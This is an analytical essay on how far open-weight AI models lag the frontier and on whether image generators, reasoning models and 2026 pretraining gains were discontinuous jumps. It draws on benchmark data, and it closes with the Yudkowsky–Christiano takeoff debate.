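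But private tests may exaggerate the lag. Organisers who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to some questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark meant to be private, which may have helped closed models cross its thresholds early. Hosting problems are unlikely to explain CAISI's results, because it ran DeepSeek V4 on servers it controlled and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

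### Longer lags on cyberattacks

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier matters for cyberattacks partly because defenders can use it to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, shorter than the six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

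AISI also warns that these results do not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was still significantly behind the best closed models.

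By October, the best open model was GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag, about seven months, on a test of understanding photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

| Measure | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
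| Epoch Capabilities Index, close scores count as a match | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, open model must score higher | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Length of task completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cyberattack tasks, AISI | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
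| Cyberattack tasks, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

### Is the catch-up time halving?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. The early era began with GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model overtook it about 17 months later. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1. The current era is that of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. It began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months.

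Three data points are a weak basis for a trend, especially when each depends on which model is chosen as the start of an era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With that model as the starting point, the catch-up time fell by less than a third between the last two eras.

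The measure also covers only the first leading model of each era. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, OpenAI and Anthropic had released several better models. The average time between leading closed releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases for the three eras. Open models were catching up in fewer months, but they were no closer measured in releases.

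Other data do not show the gap shrinking steadily. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) described a steady lag of about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine months. The evidence fits a lag that rises and falls with individual releases better than one that is shrinking toward zero.

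### Models waiting for release

All these estimates use release dates, but a developer's lead in research also depends on what it has not released:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + closed model's wait − open model's wait

Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. The public got access to a related model, Claude Fable 5, 114 days (3.7 months) later. According to Interconnects, Z.AI probably needs only days to release a finished model. If the release lag is four months and the open model is released ten days after it is finished, the lag between finished models would be about 4 + 3.7 − 0.3 = 7.4 months.

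Interconnects considers this difference in waiting time the biggest reason Chinese developers stay close to the frontier. While American companies test a finished model, their rivals can keep improving theirs. But the wait does not explain why catch-up times have fallen since 2023, because GPT-4's wait was even longer, at 218 days.

### Why a tenfold compute gap looks like a few months

Followers have far less compute than leaders. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. Epoch also estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

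A rough calculation shows how such a large handicap can produce a short lag. RAND's researchers estimated that the effective compute behind leading models had grown about 15-fold a year. Suppose a follower knows every method the leader knows but has a tenth of the compute. Its effective compute equals what the leader had t years ago, where

15^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months

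If distillation cut the compute the follower needs to a quarter, the handicap would shrink from 10-fold to 2.5-fold, and the same formula would give a lag of about four months. These figures are only illustrative, because real followers do not know every method and growth may no longer be 15-fold. They do show that a company can spend far less than the leader without being years behind, as long as methods spread and the leader's older performance quickly goes out of date.

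The lag would grow if the compute gap widened. Epoch AI thinks this could happen over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Chinese companies could offset some of this by renting or smuggling chips, or by making better ones.

### A simple model of the leader's speed

Spread clearly helps followers. Its effect on the leader depends on how much useful work others do and how much of it the leader did not already know. An illustrative model is

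leader's rate = own research + usable share × others' findings

The usable share leaves out findings that others keep secret, that the leader already has, or that stop working in larger models. Suppose others' findings are worth 5 points a year on some index. The leader then improves at these rates:

| Leader's own research | Usable share 0 | Usable share 0.2 | Usable share 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
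| 10 points a year | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| 12 points a year | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| 14 points a year | 14 | 15 | 17 |

The leader produces 12 points of research a year and can use 0.2 of the followers' 5 points, so it gains one point a year from them, a rise of 8%. If the followers can use 0.6 of the leader's research, their rate rises from 5 to 5 + 0.6 × 12 = 12.2 points a year, or by 144%. Both gain in this example, but the followers gain far more because the leader produces more research to copy.

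Openness can also change how much research the leader does itself. Suppose a norm of publishing everything raises the usable share from 0.2 to 0.6 but makes research less profitable, so the leader's own research falls from 12 points to 10. The leader still improves by 13 points a year. If competition instead pushed its own research up to 14, it would improve by 17 points a year. The dispute over spread is therefore partly about how much leaders borrow and partly about whether rivals lead them to do more research or less.

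### What leaders borrow

In 2022, OpenAI and Google were both at the frontier, and they built their image generators partly on each other's published work. This is the best evidence that leaders borrow from one another. If nobody had published, both companies would have had to rediscover much of that work on their own.

The evidence from language models is less direct. Epoch AI names DeepSeek's GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, as an example of original work by a company with little compute. It suggests that such companies may take risks that a leader would avoid, since a failed experiment costs much more in a very large training run. Open research improved GRPO after R1's release. OpenAI and Anthropic reveal too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they use GRPO or these improvements.

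Lambert makes a similar case for open weights. When Llama was the default open model, researchers in the United States and China experimented on it, and their results influenced later models. Qwen now has that role. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen by August 2026. Most of these models may teach leading developers nothing, so the count is a better guide to how many people are experimenting than to what share of their results those developers can use.

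Research on other industries suggests that companies gain from each other's work. Epoch AI cites a study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology was associated with a 2–3% rise in a company's market value. This is only indirect evidence about progress at the AI frontier, because market value doesn't measure the pace of research.

Most major advances in language models have also come from companies with plenty of compute. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Large companies can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so a small developer may never discover how valuable they are.

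### Does competition speed up the frontier?

Epoch AI's index lists 13 successive record scores for reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. OpenAI set ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. No open-weight model set a record.

Google first took the record in March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and passed o1. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released o3, which scored 147.1. Google retook the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI regained it in 23 days. If OpenAI would have released its models on the same dates anyway, Google brought these levels of performance forward by only a few weeks. But pressure from Google may have led OpenAI to work faster or release sooner, and we can't tell from the release dates which of these happened.

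After o1-preview, the frontier rose by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. The faster rate includes the gain from the reasoning method itself, so it is not good evidence for the effect of spread. The shape of the rise is more informative, because a large boost from R1's release in January 2025 should have made the line steeper, and Epoch AI describes it as linear. Individual scores are uncertain by about plus or minus three points, so a small boost might not show up in the index. A larger one could also be hidden if progress would otherwise have slowed.

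Faster releases also leave open whether spread speeds up the leaders, because companies under pressure may be delivering the same progress in smaller steps. At 14 points a year, a release every 120 days would add 4.6 points each time, and one every 51 days would add 2.0. Companies may also be spending less time on testing, which would bring release dates forward without speeding up research. Interconnects sees race dynamics in the competition between so many developers and expects them to continue.

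### Can a short lead pay for research?

If rivals can copy a discovery cheaply, the company that paid for it may not earn its money back, a problem Epoch AI connects to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a research programme costs $3 billion and brings in an extra $500 million of profit a month until rivals catch up. An eight-month lead would earn $4 billion and repay the cost, but a four-month lead would earn only $2 billion, and the company would have been better off waiting for someone else to do the research.

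There is little sign that leaders have reached this point. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025, the period when they found that catch-up was fastest. Their staff prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks. A company can keep customers after losing its lead on tests if its product is easier to use or more reliable.

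Leaders can respond to copying by publishing less, which protects their profits but leaves other teams, including other leaders, with less to build on. OpenAI did this when it hid o1's raw reasoning. Secrets still leak through gossip in Silicon Valley. Lambert contrasts this with China, where companies deliberately share ideas, and thinks breakthroughs may spread faster there. Nobody has measured how much gossip or deliberate sharing changes how fast the leading labs advance.

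### Why developers open and close their models

Developers have changed their minds about openness often enough that neither secrecy nor release looks like a settled trend:

- Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 arguing for open AI. In April 2026 the company introduced Muse Spark without releasing its weights, though it reportedly planned to offer open versions of its newer models eventually.
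- Alibaba releases most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024.
- Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models when it released ERNIE 4.5, and gave DeepSeek as one reason.
- OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025 and kept its main models closed.

OpenAI was cautious about which models it released openly. The larger gpt-oss model scored 140.7 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 when it came out two days later. Even o1, then eight months old, had scored higher than gpt-oss. This fits Habibi's finding that developers seldom openly release models far ahead of the best open ones. Such releases therefore add little to what other leading companies can already do.

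Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of why a developer might change course. In it, a business adapts the developer's AI model for its customers and can later switch to a rival's. Openness makes the first AI model easier to adapt, but some of what the business learns from the published material also makes switching easier. Experience with the first AI model, however, gives the business a reason to stay.

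When experience matters little, the developer expects to lose the customer, so it opens the model fully and charges a high fee while it can. When experience matters more, it restricts openness to make switching harder. When experience matters a great deal, it can open the model up again and charge less, because customers who use the model heavily will probably stay. Openness can therefore fall and then rise as a market develops, even if the developer's beliefs about open AI don't change.

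In Xu and colleagues' analysis, forcing a developer to open its model fully can backfire. If the developer can no longer keep the customer, it has no reason to charge a low fee at the start, and the higher fee may discourage people from adapting the model at all. This problem can disappear when experience carries over to a rival's model. The analysis holds the quality of the first model fixed, so its results concern how widely people adapt AI, not how fast the leading models improve.

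## Whether these episodes were sudden jumps

In October 2022, Irpan judged that image generation had improved discontinuously, based on what DALL·E 2 and its rivals could do. This was an impression, without figures to support it. Checking it requires a record of earlier progress, a projection from that record, and a measure of how far the new result exceeded the projection.

### Measuring a jump in years

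AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological history last updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

jump in years = (observed value − value the trend predicted) / earlier gain per year

Suppose scores on a test have been rising by 4 points a year, and the trend predicts 40 for this year. If a new system scores 52, the jump equals (52 − 40) / 4 = 3 years of progress. If the measure normally grows by a steady percentage each year, the same calculation uses logarithms. For something that doubles every year, a result four times the predicted value is a jump of log₂(4) = 2 years.

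AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and a longer one "large". It calls a jump "robust" if it judged the earlier trend clear enough that no reasonable continuation of it would include the new point.

Dividing a jump by the earlier rate of progress lets us compare ships with superconductors, but it means that fields already moving quickly need a very large jump to qualify. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would have to beat the trend by 140 points. GPT-5 scored only 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released 14 months earlier, in June 2024. An advance could therefore transform AI without counting as even a moderate discontinuity.

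### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that produced robust jumps of more than a century ahead of the trend, including the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. Another five events, including the building of the Eiffel Tower, produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 events were at least ten years ahead, but their trends were too irregular to support a firm conclusion.

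Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one robust jump of over a century. That is an upper limit on how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey jumped ten years ahead of its earlier pace. One was the error rate in an image recognition contest that a deep network called AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet was less than a decade ahead of the trend, which covered only two years of results. The other was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

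The size of a jump can depend heavily on the choice of measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, yet they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of 1858, was about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing at a steady percentage. If the growth rate was rising, as the data on British warships suggest, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

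Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by as much as 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The researchers noticed this pattern quickly and did not test it further.

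### Image quality before and after 2022

The most common measure of image generators is FID, and lower scores are better. Many developers calculated it on the same collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and the table gives scores from their papers. Some systems had trained on pictures from that collection, which made the test easier for them.

| System | Date | FID, trained on the collection | FID, not trained on it |
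|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | November 2017 | 35.49 | |
| DM-GAN | April 2019 | 32.64 | |
| OP-GAN | October 2019 | 24.70 | |
| XMC-GAN | January 2021 | 9.33 | |
| DALL·E | February 2021 | | about 28 |
| LAFITE | November 2021 | 8.12 | 26.94 |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | | 12.24 |
| Make-A-Scene | March 2022 | 7.55 | 11.84 |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | | 10.39 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | | 7.27 |

If we take the best score from either column, 2022 looks unremarkable. DALL·E 2 did worse than XMC-GAN had 15 months earlier. Imagen set a record of 7.27, but the record had fallen by an average of 6.4 points a year between November 2017 and March 2022. At that rate, it would have reached about 6.5 by May, so Imagen was slightly behind the trend.

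XMC-GAN made the largest jump on this line. It was a generative adversarial network (GAN) rather than a diffusion model. GANs are an older kind of image generator in which one network makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Up to October 2019, the record had fallen by 5.6 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 17.7 in January 2021. XMC-GAN scored 9.33, which put it (17.7 − 9.33) / 5.6 = 1.5 years ahead of the trend, or nearly four years ahead if normal progress is a steady percentage drop each year.

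The result is different in the last column, where the best score improved only from about 28 to 26.94 between February and November 2021, or 1.4 points a year. GLIDE reached 12.24 a month later, when the trend predicted 26.8. Its jump was (26.8 − 12.24) / 1.4, or just over ten years of progress, which counts as moderate. This estimate is not robust, because the trend consists of two points nine months apart, and one of them is rounded. If DALL·E's exact score was 27.5, GLIDE's jump grows to almost 20 years.

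StyleGAN-XL, another GAN, made a small jump on a separate test, in which systems draw objects from named categories and lower scores are better. BigGAN scored 6.95 in 2018 and OpenAI's guided diffusion model scored 3.94 in May 2021, an improvement of 1.1 points a year. StyleGAN-XL reached 2.30 in February 2022, about eight months ahead of that trend. Ten months later, Peebles and Xie's diffusion transformer barely improved on StyleGAN-XL's score.

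So Irpan's judgement fails on two of these comparisons and has weak support on the third, which places the jump in December 2021. But FID leaves out much of what impressed people, including whether a picture matches its caption. A GAN trained on everyday scenes can score well on other everyday scenes, though it would probably have failed at most of what people asked DALL·E 2 to draw. Nobody had measured that broader ability for long enough to establish a trend.

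Gradual progress can also produce a sudden change in what people do. Aeroplanes became faster and flew farther for 16 years without changing the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. The first one with enough range, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Image generators may have crossed a similar threshold in 2022, when their pictures became good enough to use. The public had also never had access to the original DALL·E or the full GLIDE model, so two years of progress reached most people within a few months.

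### Reasoning models

The progress that preceded reasoning models is better documented. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. On three of the measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

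The jump from the trend for models without reasoning to the trend for reasoning models was modest. On the capabilities index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130, and models without reasoning had been gaining 6 points a year. Extending that trend gives an expected score of 131.4 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. o1-preview scored 135.8, which is 4.4 points higher, or about 0.7 years of progress at the old rate. Individual scores are uncertain by about three points, or six months of progress, so the true jump could be anywhere from very small to more than a year.

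The steeper slope mattered more than the initial step. At 14 points a year instead of 6, models move another 1.3 years ahead of the old trend every year. A graph drawn in late 2024 would have shown a small step above the earlier line, but two years later the gap would be large.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It tests whether a model can write working code for unusual machine learning problems in five attempts, without tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, but it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so the acceleration may have been weaker in other areas.

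The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it at April 2024 on the index, five months before o1-preview was released. On METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, progress sped up in October 2024, by 40% compared with 90% on the index.

The graph for the whole industry may also hide separate changes at each company. In a recent AI forum comment (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 change was OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale training in reasoning, but Anthropic got it later. Others credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help its staff write code. If nostalgebraist is right, a method can spread within weeks but take a year to show its full effect at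 a second company, because learning how to train a reasoning model takes much less work than training one on a large scale.

### How one idea can pay off for years

A single invention can account for most of the progress in a field without causing a large jump when it appears. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied which changes in method reduced the compute needed to train language models between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with particular improvements removed. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary.

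They expressed each improvement as an efficiency gain, meaning how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data (the Chinchilla laws) | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
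| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Successive gains multiply, so their shares add up only after taking logarithms. The transformer's share is log 352 / log 3,360 = 2.55 / 3.53, or 72%.

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, but most of its 352-fold gain was not available then. The gain grows with the size of the training run. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a low level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77-fold for the largest runs of 2017. Their figures imply roughly this relationship:

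efficiency gain = constant × compute^0.35

The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the gain grew by a factor of 4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.6 a year. At that rate, a new design that was ten times as efficient as the old one in the year of its invention would be about 16 times as efficient a year later, 27 times after two years and 115 times after five. This would require no further inventions, as long as developers kept paying for larger training runs.

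On a graph, this looks like a moderate step followed by years of steady improvement. Slow adoption smooths the line further. For example, image diffusion models mostly used an older design until the end of 2022.

How fast efficiency appears to grow also depends on the baseline. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. In a series of these models, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers. The models stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout the series.

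When a published method's gains grow with compute, it also helps a rich company more than a university. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for very small training runs, all the improvements together may have raised training efficiency only about 20-fold. A small team could even test a valuable idea and see little benefit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts saves 10% at one scale and makes training four times as efficient with 100,000 times more compute.

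The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. Over that range, a small error in the exponent becomes a large error in the result. Few people have tuned large LSTMs, so the comparison may also understate how well they can perform. An earlier, widely used estimate of the total gain was 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

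Better training data could be part of the missing factor, since the experiments did not test it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a small scale, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer designs. These results are compatible with the transformer's earlier dominance, because the comparison starts two years after it appeared. They suggest that recent progress has come more from many improvements to data than from any one new design.

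### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads a text it has not seen, and at each point it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next:

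loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, 0.77, and it would be zero if the model gave each token a probability of 1.

OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on code from its own software. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

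This is a change of slope, so the size of the jump depends on when one measures it. In the nine months to November 2026, the faster line fell by 0.75 × 0.156 = 0.117. At the old rate that would have taken 5.3 years, so OpenAI was about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend. The gain came from several models, not a single release. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. That range puts OpenAI about two to seven years ahead.

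The old trend may be a poor baseline. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025 that scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. A trend line using only the best model at each date would therefore show part of the improvement a year earlier.

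gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the long flat stretch and the steep fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years. It then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to much larger training runs, all at around the same time. This fits a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the steep fall is mostly delayed progress, and it should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

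Problems with the measurement could account for some of the change. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the loss. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Training on a larger share of code would also lower the loss on code without improving predictions of other text to the same degree. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, but OpenAI did not publish those figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from better methods and how much from more compute.

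*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had not been flat beforehand. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's acceleration was purely a measurement error, and it supports the idea that OpenAI's pause exaggerated the acceleration.

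The acceleration of early 2026 does not appear in broader measures of ability, either Epoch AI's index or a similar one from METR. The opposite happened with reasoning models in 2024, when the acceleration appeared in capability scores but not in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning.

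### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, game-like environments whose rules and goals the player must discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

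The formula for a jump isn't useful here because the test had no earlier trend. If scores would have risen by 1 point a year before March, the November result was almost 69 years early, or almost 700 years early at a tenth of a point a year. The formula divides by the yearly rise, so any rise close to zero produces an enormous jump.

Percentage scores can also rise abruptly while ability improves steadily. The formula that CAISI used to compare models makes the chance of success depend on ability minus difficulty. A score of 1% corresponds to a difference of −4.6, and a score of 70.3% to +0.9. If ability rose by the same amount every month between March and November, and all tasks were equally hard, the scores would be:

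| Months after launch | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 2 | −3.2 | 4% |
| 4 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 6 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 8 | +0.9 | 70% |

The score rises by 3 points in the first two months and by 32 in the last two, although ability improves at a constant rate. The real scores may have followed a different path, and two endpoints are not enough to rule out a single leap. Progress was fast in either case, since the odds of success rose more than 230-fold in eight months.

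A setup adapted for OpenAI's models raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points, to 100%, so some of the remaining difficulty lay in how the model was connected to the test. OpenAI did not have a long lead. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

New tests of this kind tend to make progress look sudden because their designers choose tasks that current models fail, so scores on each version start near zero however much models have improved since the last one. Scores on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, rose similarly, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra 18 months later.

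## What these episodes imply for forecasts of AI

Long before these episodes, researchers argued about whether AI would advance suddenly or gradually. Their main concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. If AGI arrives in one leap, a single project could end up far ahead of everyone else with little warning, whereas if weaker versions come first, rivals and governments will have time to respond. The spread of image generators and reasoning models is evidence about part of this argument, but both began well short of AGI.

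### Yudkowsky: one insight could put a project far ahead

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He argued that programmers with insights into intelligence might gain "discontinuous advantages" over those without them.

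He also expected a threshold effect once AI could improve AI, and compared it to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, neutrons from one split atom can split others. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last, then

neutrons after n generations = starting number × kⁿ

Over 10,000 generations, a small change in k has a large effect on a burst of neutrons. With k = 0.9994, the burst shrinks to about 0.25% of its original size. With k = 1.0006, the value the Chicago reactor reached, it grows about 400-fold.

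Eight days later, in *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would either peter out or "go FOOM", his term for an extremely rapid rise in ability. He thought growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader objected that Yudkowsky's equation, in which ability grows at a rate of m × ability, works for any value of m and has no dividing line between slow and fast. Yudkowsky answered a similar objection by saying that human timescales cover only a small part of a large range of possible speeds. But that answer depends on how likely each speed is, which the equation does not determine.

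Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the question in an online debate, where Yudkowsky argued that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have almost none of the effect. He said that nobody had launched a currency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His main example was that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have not built a tenth of a spaceship.

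AI agents provide some support for this. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how programmers discovered in December 2025 that they could leave whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin knew of no new method behind the change, and thinks the model had simply become less likely to fail at each step. If a single mistake ruins a task, then

chance of success = (chance of getting each step right)^(number of steps)

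A modest improvement in per-step accuracy can make an unreliable tool useful. On a task with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

These episodes give less support to the idea that an insight gives its inventor a long lead. Yudkowsky named the transformer and AlphaFold 2 as examples of sudden progress. The transformer accounts for most of a decade's gains in efficiency, but those gains grew over several years, and Google had published the idea. Academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months. We can't infer from these cases how long a lead would last if the inventor kept the insight secret, or whether self-improving AI has a threshold that nobody has crossed yet.

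### Christiano: weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, expects any world-changing AI to follow slightly worse systems that can do nearly the same things. If one system could improve itself enormously in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, so self-improvement would have started with the earlier system.

Christiano's "slow takeoff" is still fast. It means that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. Christiano also imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research repeatedly, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the total time is

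12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Research in this series is already eight times as fast after 21 months, without any jump along the way. In practice, chip shortages or slow experiments would interrupt the series at some point.

Christiano expects rivals to stay close because of how much they invest. In his view, AlphaGo pulled ahead because a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had set the record, and even then the jump was worth only a few years of progress. In a crowded field, the leading teams have already found the easy improvements. He said pulling ahead would be hard, though possible, once companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Wiblin estimates that the industry will spend about $600 billion on data centres and other AI capital in 2026, which roughly meets that condition.

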